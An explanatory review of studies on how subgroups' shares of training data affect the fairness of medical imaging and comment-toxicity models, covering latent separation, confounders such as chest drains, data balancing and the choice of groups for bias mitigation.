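A model can sometimes perform better on one group when it is trained on another group's data than when it is trained on that group's own. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline the liver, pancreas and kidneys in CT scans from two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS. They compared models trained only on men with models trained on the same number of women, and made the same comparison between people under 50 and people over 70.

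The researchers mainly used the Dice score, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the model's outline overlaps with a human's. Training on men gave a higher score for men in all eight combinations of organ and collection, and for women in seven of the eight. Many of these differences were small, and the researchers ran 64 significance tests on sex and age, so about three would be positive by chance.

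The largest differences in Dice score were for men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator, where the model trained on women did about 6% worse than the one trained on men. In AMOS, the model trained on men did 1.25% better on women's left kidneys than the one trained on women, a statistically significant difference. In both datasets, the model trained on people over 70 outlined the left kidney significantly better in people under 50.

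Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the organs matters more than the patients' sex. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres among the men and 69 among the women, so the men's scans gave a model a wider range of sizes to learn from. Across their experiments, training sets with more varied organ volumes tended to give better results, particularly in TotalSegmentator. This is only a correlation, and the researchers could not match the groups perfectly for scanner, hospital and type of scan.

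The result makes sense if the two groups have in common the features that the model uses. The edge of a kidney looks similar in men and women, so a woman's scan may teach the model little that a man's would not. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model represents the two groups differently.

### When one group's cases are harder

The effect of a group's share of the training data can differ between sex and age, even in the same collection of images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used images from the ISIC archive to build training sets with seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female. Each set had the same number of images, and half of the lesions were malignant. They repeated the tests with five random selections of images.

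The proportion of men and women in the training data affected the standard model's performance gap between the sexes, but not symmetrically. The model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the data. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%, and better on women only when the data were all female.

The youngest age group had the best results whatever the mix of ages in the training data. The training sets in this experiment also differed in size, so a group's number of images did not always change with its share. The counts below are approximate.

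| Training set | Total images | Aged 50 or under | Aged 81 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly younger | 4,740 | 1,659 (35%) | 237 (5%) |
| Equal shares | 4,120 | 824 (20%) | 824 (20%) |
| Mostly older | 2,348 | 117 (5%) | 822 (35%) |

Even with about 117 training images, people aged 50 or under had the highest AUC. The oldest group had almost the same number of images in the last two sets, so comparing those sets does not show what adding images of older people would do. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that lesions are harder to classify on older skin because wrinkles and changes in pigment obscure them, but they did not test this explanation directly.

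Earlier work on the same archive found the opposite pattern for age. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect melanoma on 1,744 images. People under 60 supplied 62% of the images, but the AUC was 0.76 for them and 0.84 for older people. The sexes were almost equally represented (886 images from men and 858 from women), but the AUC was 0.76 for men and 0.90 for women. The researchers suggest that sex may affect how difficult a lesion is to diagnose. The age gap reversed between the two studies, so the difficulty of a group's cases probably depends on which lesions a dataset includes as well as on the patients' skin.

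A larger dataset may reduce the effect of unequal shares. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with those of Sies and colleagues, who tested a commercial skin-cancer program. Most of the program's more than 150,000 training images came from men, but its performance did not differ significantly between the sexes. This fits the scaling model, in which a minority's share matters less once the minority has many records.

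Noisier labels can also make a group harder to learn. Borza and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a model has to find a cut-off on one variable, and random noise affects whether people near the cut-off get a positive label. The expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is

√(2/π) × (σ<sub>0</sub>/√*n*<sub>0</sub> − σ<sub>1</sub>/√*n*<sub>1</sub>)

where σ is now the amount of noise in each group's labels. The difference is zero when *n*<sub>0</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> = σ<sub>0</sub>²/σ<sub>1</sub>². If one group's labels have twice as much noise, it needs four times as many records, which means 80% of a training set with two groups. But this applies only to random noise. If the labels are consistently wrong in one direction, as in the example of the job applicants, more records will repeat the error.

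Sometimes the model is too simple to learn the harder group's pattern. In the Adult census data, Borza and colleagues found that changing the shares by race, age or sex had little effect except near 0% and 100%. Allowing the model more and deeper decision trees generally narrowed the gaps at every mix and often improved overall accuracy. A better model may therefore remove some of the error that more data seems unable to fix.

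### When the gap comes from the dataset

If a model performed differently for men and women because of their anatomy, the gap should be similar in different datasets. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this with the NIH and Stanford chest X-rays (*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, 2023). They trained models on training sets of a fixed size that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. They used one image per patient because some patients had more than 80 and would otherwise have had too much influence.

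For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the NIH models did better on men at every mix of men and women, even when all the training images were of women. The Stanford models did better on women. A group's share of the training images did affect performance, strongly for some diseases, but for most combinations of disease and dataset, the models did not consistently do better on the majority group.

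One theory was that breast tissue obscures women's lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, which removed the breasts, but the gap remained. They then tested each pneumothorax model on the dataset it had not been trained on. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only on NIH test images, whichever dataset supplied the training images. This suggests that something about the NIH images or labels is responsible, and the researchers found signs that NIH had more label errors. Wrong labels in a test set can make a model look worse than it is, and can create an apparent gap if they are more common in one group.

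A confounder, a third factor linked to both the group and the result, could also explain such a gap. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models for both collections did worse on patients with pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. If more of the men with pneumothorax in a dataset had drains, a model would appear better at detecting the disease in men, whatever their share of the training data.

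Among hospitals, too, the site that supplies more training data does not always get better results. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, examined a model trained largely on 54,706 mammograms from two sites. Site 1 supplied 54% of them and had a slightly higher rate of cancer, but the model did better at site 2, where sensitivity was 14.45% higher and the AUC 3% higher. This is weak evidence about the effect of shares, because the two sites' shares were nearly equal and the researchers did not vary them.

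Changing a group's share of the training data can introduce a confounder. Borza and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 intensive care records in two ways. When they drew patients directly from the whole pool, a larger share generally helped a group or made no difference. In the second method, they could raise a group's share only by choosing which hospitals to sample, which also changed things other than the patients' demographics. With this method, for ethnicity and sex, raising one group's share above its level in the test data made the model worse for everyone.

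### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing group sizes does not remove an association between group and diagnosis. Hospitals X and Y in the earlier example already had equal shares of the data but very different disease rates. To remove the association, the developer could keep 100 records from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, or give the rarer combinations four times as much weight.

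Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call this "joint balancing" and show that whether it works depends on the causal relationships in the data. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as small or large, using images with a band of red or blue noise whose colour usually matched the answer. On test images where colour and answer were unrelated, the model's accuracy was 72% overall and 38% for the worst combination of colour and answer. After joint balancing, these figures rose to 88% and 84%.

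The researchers then added a second clue, a green cross whose position was also associated with the answer. When they balanced the data for colour but not for the cross, overall accuracy was only 65%. In another version, the colour of the noise depended on both the answer and the attribute they were balancing, so the model could not separate the two. Accuracy for the worst combination was zero, even with balanced data. The problem with the cross could also occur in hospital X-rays if the developer balanced the data by hospital but the use of portable machines was still associated with disease.

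Balancing can also discard useful information when the input causes the label. For example, readers rate a product review as helpful because of its text, whereas in an X-ray the label causes the input, because the disease changes the image. Schrouff and colleagues added an artificial marker to Amazon reviews that was associated with helpfulness. Joint balancing raised accuracy for the worst combination of marker and helpfulness from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on data like the model's own training set was only 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained without joint balancing.

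The loss occurs because joint balancing can create a new association. Suppose reviews with the marker tend to get higher ratings for some hidden reason, so a review without it needs better writing to get the same rating. If the developer selects reviews so that both kinds have the same ratings, those without the marker will be better written on average. A further correction that makes the model ignore anything linked to the marker would then also make it ignore some of the writing quality.

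Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on photographs of celebrities, a case where nobody knows all the causes. The model had to detect blond hair, which about half of the women in the data had but only 7% of the men. Joint balancing raised accuracy for the worst combination of sex and hair colour from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Using the unbalanced data, they then penalised the model if its predictions differed by sex among people with the same hair colour. This almost eliminated the difference between the sexes, but accuracy for the worst combination fell to 15%. They take this as a sign of another confounder, though they found no single attribute in the balanced data that was strongly associated with hair colour.

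## What does comparing many attributes in one dataset reveal?

Studies have reached different conclusions about how much a group's share of the training data matters, but they also differ in the diseases, models and amounts of data they use. If age has a large effect in one study and sex has almost none in another, any of these differences could be the reason. Alloula and colleagues remove most of these differences by testing many attributes within the same dataset, keeping the task, model and training set size fixed and changing only the attribute that divides the records. They also divide the records at random, which gives an idea of how large an effect can arise by chance.

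### How the experiments work

The study uses three real datasets and one artificial one.

| Data | Prediction | Attributes | Fine-tuning records | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (the Boston collection) | Pleural effusion | 10 | 22,353 | 26,590 |
| Skin images (HAM10000) | Malignant or benign | 4 | 3,184 | 1,000 |
| Online comments (Civil Comments) | Toxic or not | 5 | 24,000 | 12,243 |
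| Coloured handwritten digits | Odd or even | 2 | 24,000 | 4,000 |

In each experiment, the researchers first train a model on a random part of the dataset, in its natural proportions. They then fine-tune the model, or continue training it, on other records in which they control each subgroup's allocation. For X-ray view, for example, they test eleven allocations, from no lateral images to only lateral images. They run each test nine times, pairing each of three initial models with each of three random selections of records.

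Full fine-tuning can change the whole model, while last-layer fine-tuning changes only the final calculation, which turns the model's internal representation of an input into a prediction.

To measure allocation sensitivity, the researchers fit a straight line to the model's performance on a subgroup at different allocations. One of their performance measures is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A slope of 0.034 means that balanced accuracy rises by about 3.4 percentage points as the subgroup's allocation goes from 0% to 100%.

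The scaling formula from Rolf and colleagues gave estimates that were too unstable to use. For one sex in the X-ray data, one constant was estimated at 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. A straight-line fit is more stable, though it can miss sharp changes near 0% and 100%.

### Large differences between attributes

The table gives the slopes under full fine-tuning. The label gap is the difference between the two groups in how common the positive label (effusion, malignancy or toxicity) is.

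| Attribute and groups | Smaller group's share of the data | Label gap (points) | Balanced accuracy slope | AUC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | | | | |
| View: frontal or lateral | 35% | 10 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Procedure: portable or fixed scanner | 46% | 24 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Patient's position: lying or upright | 23% | 15 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Support devices: present or absent | 23% | 22 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
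| Age: under or over 60 | 44% | 12 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Sex | 49% | 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Insurance: private or not | 27% | 5 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Language: English or other | 12% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Marital status: married or not | 44% | 5 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Race: White or non-White | 34% | 8 | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Random | – | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Skin images** | | | | |
| Source: two named sources or the rest | 38% | 10 | 0.129 | 0.077 |
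| Location: trunk or extremity | 38% | 1 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Sex | 46% | 11 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| Age: under or over 50 | 46% | 19 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| Random | 47% | 1 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| **Comments** | | | | |
| Mention of sexual orientation | 3% | 15 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| Mention of race | 9% | 16 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Mention of religion | 16% | 2 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Mention of gender | 20% | 5 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
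| Year: before or after 2017 | 24% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

In the X-ray data, a group's allocation hardly mattered when groups were defined by sex or race, but it did matter when they were defined by view. The model, task and images were the same, so a researcher who had studied only sex and race, or only view, could not have safely extended the conclusion to other attributes. This is the main experimental argument for checking many attributes.

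Results for one attribute do not transfer between datasets either. The slope for sex is 0.004 in the X-rays and 0.058 in the skin images. This second comparison is less controlled, because the skin model had a different design and was fine-tuned on about a seventh as many images. In a further test on the X-rays, smaller fine-tuning sets gave slightly higher sensitivity.

Acquisition attributes have the steepest slopes in both image datasets. In the comment dataset, however, the year of a comment, which is also an acquisition attribute, had the smallest effect of the five attributes tested. The other four describe what a comment mentions rather than who wrote it, so they don't measure whether the data include enough writers of a given religion or race.

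A random grouping should have a slope of zero, but the slopes were −0.010 in the skin images and 0.008 in the comments. Effects of about 0.01 in those datasets could therefore be due to chance, and the 0.013 for comment year is barely larger. The standard deviation over the nine runs was only 0.003 for both random groupings, so the variation between runs understates the uncertainty. The table has only one random grouping per dataset, and testing many would give a better estimate of how large chance effects can be.

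Even the larger slopes may mean small gains in practice. If the linear trend held, raising the share of lateral X-rays from 35% to 50% would improve balanced accuracy on them by about half a percentage point. Raising the share of comments that mention sexual orientation from 3% to 50% would add about 4.4 points, although the linear trend is least reliable at such low shares.

### Why a model might be sensitive to one attribute and not another

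Alloula and colleagues explain the differences with the latent separation hypothesis. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and makes its prediction from that list. Latent separation is the distance between two subgroups' representations among records with the same label. The hypothesis is that the further apart these representations are before fine-tuning, the more the subgroups' allocation during fine-tuning matters.

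If a model represents X-rays of men and women with an effusion similarly, a rule it learns from men should also work for women. But an effusion looks different from the front and from the side. If the model represents the two views differently, a rule learned from frontal images may fail on lateral ones.

The first test of this used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, which depends on its shape and not its colour. In the model's representations, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. Reducing the share of low or high digits in the training data sharply lowered accuracy on those digits. Changing the share of red or green digits had almost no effect, and the model worked on a colour missing from the fine-tuning data.

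Colour and digit size each split the data into two equal groups with the same proportion of odd digits and the same initial accuracy. Common explanations based on a group's scarcity, its label rate or the model's initial accuracy therefore could not have predicted the result.

### How the researchers estimate separation

For each real dataset, the researchers take the first-stage model's representations of the test records, which have 1,024 numbers each in the X-ray model. They then use principal component analysis to combine correlated numbers into a smaller set of components, and keep enough to account for at least 70% of the variation, which is between 2 and 81 components depending on the model and dataset.

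They then divide the range of each component into 50 bins and calculate the total variation distance between the two subgroups for each label. The final figure is the average over components and labels. Two other distances, Wasserstein and Fréchet, gave correlated results.

This average can miss differences. If two subgroups had completely different values on one of 50 components and identical distributions on the rest, their distance would be only 0.02. Two subgroups can also match on every component separately but differ in how the components combine, as in the earlier dataset of black men and white women.

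### What the theorem proves

Alloula and colleagues also prove that low separation limits the effect of allocation, under three assumptions:

1. The fine-tuning datasets differ in the subgroups' shares, but not in the overall label rate or the label rate within each subgroup.
2. Fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so the representations stay fixed.
3. Each classifier is the best possible one for its training data.

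If the total variation distance between the representations of two subgroups with the same label is at most ε, the probability that a patient's representation falls in any given set differs by at most ε between the subgroups. A last-layer classifier predicts disease for one set of representations and no disease for the rest, so the proportions of ill patients it detects in the two subgroups differ by at most ε.

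It follows that the classifier's accuracy on ill patients in either subgroup is within ε of its accuracy on all ill patients. The same is true for healthy patients, and for a second classifier fine-tuned with different allocations. Averaging over the two labels gives

abs(change in subgroup accuracy) ≤ 2ε + abs(change in overall accuracy)

The proof in the paper's appendix gives a looser limit of 4ε because it adds the errors for the two labels instead of averaging them. Under the tighter limit, if ε = 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, a subgroup's accuracy could change by at most 0.062.

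The first assumption is restrictive because, if two subgroups have different disease rates, changing their shares also changes the overall rate. By the researchers' count, it holds for 10 of the study's 25 groupings, including the random ones.

The limit is also loose in practice. Outside the skin images, it was mostly between 0 and 0.4, while the balanced accuracy slopes for last-layer fine-tuning were at most 0.014 in the X-rays and 0.004 in the comments. For the skin images, the limit was always above 1 and therefore uninformative. Because the estimated separation is an average over components, it can be lower than the theorem's ε, so it cannot guarantee that a subgroup's accuracy will stay within the limit.

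The theorem works in only one direction. Subgroups with nearly identical representations cannot be very sensitive to allocation, but well-separated ones need not be.

### Does separation predict sensitivity?

In all three real datasets, Alloula and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between separation and the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. AUC also tended to fall more for groupings with greater separation when one subgroup was missing from the fine-tuning data.

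Full fine-tuning produced equally significant correlations and larger effects. When the researchers trained models from scratch in a single stage, the loss slopes were about ten times as steep as with last-layer fine-tuning and still correlated with separation.

To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers added a penalty to the first stage of training for the X-ray model. The penalty increased with the distance between the average representations of frontal and lateral images with the same label. This reduced separation and narrowed the performance gap between the views. The slope of accuracy against allocation fell from 0.016 to −0.007.

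This result supports the hypothesis, but it is preliminary evidence from one attribute in one dataset. The penalty also reduced overall accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and a model that has learned less about the disease may gain less from any change in its data, regardless of the separation. In addition, the main last-layer experiments gave a slope of only 0.001 for the same attribute and kind of fine-tuning, so the starting slope varied between experiments by almost as much as the penalty appeared to change it.

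### A test with two radiology foundation models

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to particular tasks. Alloula and colleagues tested two, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They used each model to convert the Boston X-rays into representations, then trained only a final classification layer on 16,000 of them. This approach is closer to how a hospital with limited data might work.

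Imaging attributes were the most separated in both models, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers predicted that allocation would matter in the same order. Equal shares of the two views, or of portable and fixed scanners, raised average subgroup accuracy by more than 2 percentage points in CheXagent and more than 3 in RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Equal shares by sex or race made little difference. Correlations between separation and sensitivity to allocation ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

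The comparison was between a training set with equal shares of the two groups and one with only a single group. A developer whose data already include 35% lateral images would probably gain less from balancing. Each result also comes from only three runs.

A developer could still use the method to decide which data to collect first. Measuring separation requires running existing images through a model once, while measuring sensitivity directly requires training many versions of the model. But the method cannot identify the best mix, and Alloula and colleagues warn that precise targets, such as 40% women and 60% men, would be unreliable because of noise, confounding and differences in how informative the records are.

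### Other explanations for the correlations

Each correlation is calculated from only a few groupings, including the random ones: 11 for the X-rays, 6 for the comments and 5 for the skin images. A correlation of 0.9 from five points is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99.

Some of the attributes also overlap. Patients X-rayed on portable machines are often very ill, so they are more likely to be lying down and to have tubes or other support devices. In the X-ray data, effusion was present in 35% of portable images, 35% of images of patients lying down and 39% of images with support devices. All three attributes may partly reflect how ill the patients were.

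Alloula and colleagues reject the idea that under-represented or poorly served groups always benefit most from more data, because it does not fit all their datasets. In the comments, however, the slope is always steeper when the smaller group is rarer in the full dataset. It is steepest for mentions of sexual orientation (3% of comments) and shallowest for the random halves, so the comments cannot show whether separation or scarcity is the better explanation. Scarcity does not explain the X-ray results, where the smaller language group has only 12% of the images but a slope of 0.001.

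Different label rates are another possible explanation. Effusion is much more common in portable X-rays than in fixed-scanner ones, so changing the share of portable images also changes how common the disease is in the training data. A model fine-tuned mostly on fixed-scanner images may give probabilities that are too low for portable ones. Its loss on portable images would rise even if it ranked the patients just as well.

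The study's tables suggest that the label gap matters. With last-layer fine-tuning, its correlation with the size of the loss slope is 0.81 for the X-rays, 0.79 for the skin images and 0.97 for the comments. AUC, which depends only on ranking, hardly changed in the X-ray and comment experiments, with slopes of at most 0.003. Full fine-tuning produced larger AUC slopes, such as 0.016 for procedure compared with 0.002 for sex, so label rates probably don't explain everything.

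Lesion location is the hardest result to reconcile with the hypothesis. Malignancy rates are almost the same on the trunk and the extremities (16% and 17%), so the label gap cannot explain a difference between them. The separation between the two was also about the same as for a random grouping. Yet under full fine-tuning, location had a slope of 0.082, the second highest in the skin data and well above those for sex and age.

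The estimate of separation may have been too noisy to detect a real difference. The test set had 1,000 skin images, only 175 of them malignant. Dividing so few images among 50 bins makes any two groups look different. If the bins were equally full, two random halves would have an average distance of about 0.3. In the study, every grouping of the skin images, including the random one, had a distance above 0.25.

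Noise can also make rare groups look more separated than common ones. If the test comments had the same proportions as the full dataset, about 367 would mention sexual orientation, and about 95 of those would be toxic. If the bins were equally full, their distance from the other comments would be about 0.24 by chance alone, compared with about 0.10 for random halves. Comparing groups of the same size would remove this difference.

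### Related findings from 2026

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study how data allocation affects performance. Each record has a label and one other attribute, each with two values, which makes four combinations. The label shifts one part of the record's representation and the attribute shifts another. The researchers calculated the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 mixes of the four combinations, then its accuracy on balanced test data. Equal shares gave an accuracy of 0.921, but a tenth of the mixes scored at least 0.918, so many unequal mixes did about as well.

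The same model shows why high separation does not always lead to high sensitivity. If the attribute is unrelated to the label in the training data, the best classifier does not use the part of the representation that depends on the attribute, so the groups' shares have no effect, however far apart the groups are. In real images, allocation can matter for another reason, which is that the disease looks different in the two groups, as Alloula and colleagues suggest for frontal and lateral X-rays.

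An experiment on the Boston X-rays also found that separation is a poor guide to performance gaps. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from different layers of the foundation model RAD-DINO. They predicted patients' race with an AUC of about 0.95 from the late layers and 0.86 to 0.88 from the early ones. Yet classifiers built from the early layers had some of the largest performance gaps. The researchers did not vary the groups' allocations, so this is not a direct test of the latent separation hypothesis. Still, developers should measure performance gaps directly instead of inferring them from separation.

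Recorded attributes can also miss important groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in the Stanford X-rays, using a version of the collection with more than 80 recorded attributes. They used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 clusters, then checked which attributes were most common in each. The clusters were associated most strongly with acquisition attributes, such as view, and less strongly with race and sex.

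The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups based on recorded attributes. The range across clusters was wider partly because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form them. The model flagged almost everyone in the worst cluster, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts there but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. But some differences had no obvious explanation in the recorded attributes. For example, two clusters with similar attributes differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

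Moving records around within one dataset is also easier than finding new ones. A developer who needs more patients in a group usually has to get them from another hospital, whose records may differ in other ways. In tests on intensive care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that adding data from the sources with the most patients in a subgroup, or the highest proportion of them, did not reliably improve results for that subgroup. The slopes in the table therefore show the effect of adding records that resemble the existing ones.

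### Low sensitivity does not mean equal performance

A performance gap can exist even when the slope is near zero, because the model could do worse for a group at every allocation. In that case, changing the allocation is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for other causes, such as label errors or the decision threshold.

The Stanford X-rays show that a model can detect a condition more often in a smaller group than in a larger one. In the tests by Bissoto and colleagues, the model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in White patients, although White patients had about 11 times as many test images. Among patients without an enlarged heart, the model correctly cleared 89% of Black patients and 94% of White patients, so false alarms were also more common for Black patients. Similarly, *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that models that generate text from the Boston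 X-rays almost always did best on Black patients, who had less than half as many images as White patients.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 133 models with one decision threshold for everyone and attributed the differences between groups to that threshold. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a low AUC slope does not rule out such differences.

A low slope also applies only to the groups tested. Alloula and colleagues divided every attribute in two, so all non-White patients were in one group and everyone over 60 was in another. They caution that a low slope for White and non-White patients does not mean that the mix of ethnic groups is unimportant. A shortage of one small ethnic group could harm the model's performance for that group without much effect on the non-White average. The choice of groups may also affect attempts to correct a model. In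 *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose this as a reason why such attempts often fail.

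## Which attributes should be analysed, and how should people be divided into groups?

Most fairness research concerns sex, race or age. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 papers and found that age, race, gender and country accounted for 79.5% of the work, and the first three alone for about 72.5%. However, a summary in the survey gives 79.5% for age, gender and race without country. The survey counted 24 papers on gender, two on religion and one on marital status.

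Later counts are similar. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 papers published up to 2021, which used 36 datasets. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no paper used this information to define groups. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found only eight papers on discrimination against disabled people, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still calls sex, race and age the most commonly studied attributes.

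### Why these attributes, and why others

Researchers usually choose these attributes partly because the law forbids discrimination based on them, often in response to a long history of it. But the law does not fully explain the choice. Simson and colleagues compared eight legal sources, including human rights charters and US lending law. All eight protect religion, but the datasets lack it. Only four protect age, which researchers use often.

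Convenience partly explains why researchers often analyse sex, race and age. Soremekun and colleagues note that many tables already include these attributes and that they are easy to change in a test. Over half of the software engineering papers they examined used the same four datasets. Familiar categories also make studies easier to compare. But researchers sometimes use these categories even when the data don't support them. Of 22 papers that used a popular set of German credit records, ten reported extracting each person's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it.

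For medical imaging, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, suggest also checking breast density, body mass index, whether the patient was hospitalised, and the brand of scanner. They also note that the groups that need protection differ between regions. A list written for the United States would probably omit caste, which matters in India.

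### What merging groups can hide

Researchers often reduce an attribute to two groups. Simson and colleagues could determine how 59 papers had handled the six racial categories in the COMPAS criminal records. Of these, 53 had kept only two groups, by merging or deleting the others, and one had kept all six. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviewed 60 conference papers on fairness that discussed race, and found that few described how they had chosen their categories and even fewer justified the choice.

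To see the effect of merging groups, suppose that the patients in group A of the invented X-ray example are white and those in groups B and C are not. A developer collects new training and test sets of 10,000 X-rays each, with the same numbers from each group. In every group, 10% of patients are ill.

| Group | Share of target population | Records in each set | Allocation/prevalence | Ill patients in test set | Detected |
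|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (white) | 65% | 6,500 | 1.00 | 650 | 585 (90%) |
| B | 20% | 3,300 | 1.65 | 330 | 297 (90%) |
| C | 15% | 200 | 0.13 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| B and C merged (non-white) | 35% | 3,500 | 1.00 | 350 | 309 (88%) |

With two groups, the dataset matches its target population exactly, and the model does almost as well on non-white patients as on white ones. With three groups, group C has about an eighth of the records it should have, and the model misses 40% of the ill patients in that group. The shortage also hides this poor result, because group C contributes little to the merged non-white score. If groups B and C had their population shares in the test set, the model would detect 77% of ill non-white patients.

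This can happen with real categories too. Alloula and colleagues cite research by Movva and colleagues on models that predict patients' risk of illness. The models' performance often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them.

Splitting groups further soon leaves too few people in each to measure detection rates reliably. Even the 60% for group C is uncertain, since 12 detections out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. If the developer divided group C by sex and five age bands, the ten groups would have an average of two ill patients each. With a true detection rate of 60%, the measured rate in a group of two would be 100% about a third of the time and zero about a sixth of the time, by chance alone.

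When an attribute is missing from many records, analysts may have to use broad groups. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of software that reviews requests for approval of medical treatment. Of 7,166 cases, 6,226 had no recorded race, and the company classed 757 of the rest as white and 164 as non-white. Dividing those 164 cases further would have produced very small groups, but a good result for all 164 together would not show that the software worked well for each group within them.

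The best compromise is usually to record detailed categories and merge them only for a particular calculation, because people recorded only as "non-white" cannot be separated into more specific groups later. Age is also better recorded exactly, since exact ages cannot be recovered from age brackets. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) cites a survey that lists treating age as a category among the main sources of age-related bias in AI.

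### When correcting for the wrong groups does harm

The choice of groups also matters when a developer tries to reduce a model's bias. Bias mitigation methods change how a model trains in order to help groups it serves badly, and most need someone to define those groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues tested the same methods with many groupings.

The experiment was based on the gap in model performance between men's and women's chest X-rays. Weng and colleagues had studied this gap, which balancing the sexes did not remove. Other researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as clues to disease, were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

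Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In each, one attribute served as a shortcut to the label, and the strength of the shortcut depended on a second attribute.

| Data | Prediction | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Odd or even | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| Stanford chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | Pacemaker | Sex |
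| Celebrity photographs | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the X-ray training data, for example, a pacemaker and an effusion were either both present or both absent for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers and effusions were unrelated. Without correction, the models' AUC was 0.10 to 0.25 lower on the test data than on data like their training set.

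The researchers tried four methods. Two change the weight of records. Resampling draws equally from each group during training, and group distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to the group that currently has the highest error. The other two methods change the model. One gives each group its own final layer, and the other makes the groups' internal representations more alike.

The best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 compared with no correction, while the worst groupings lowered it by up to 0.08 with the two reweighting methods. Grouping by the second attribute alone, such as sex, worsened performance in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, even though the uncorrected models performed differently across those groups. Random groupings generally worsened performance too.

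The next table gives average results for the two reweighting methods. It compares accuracy between the groups defined by the second attribute, which are men and women for the X-rays.

| Groups used for correction | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
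| Second attribute, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |

The declines of about one point are smaller than the variation between runs, so these averages are better evidence that grouping by sex does not help than that it does harm. The improvement from using the shortcut is much larger, so the best way to help the worse-served sex was to use groups that took the pacemaker into account.

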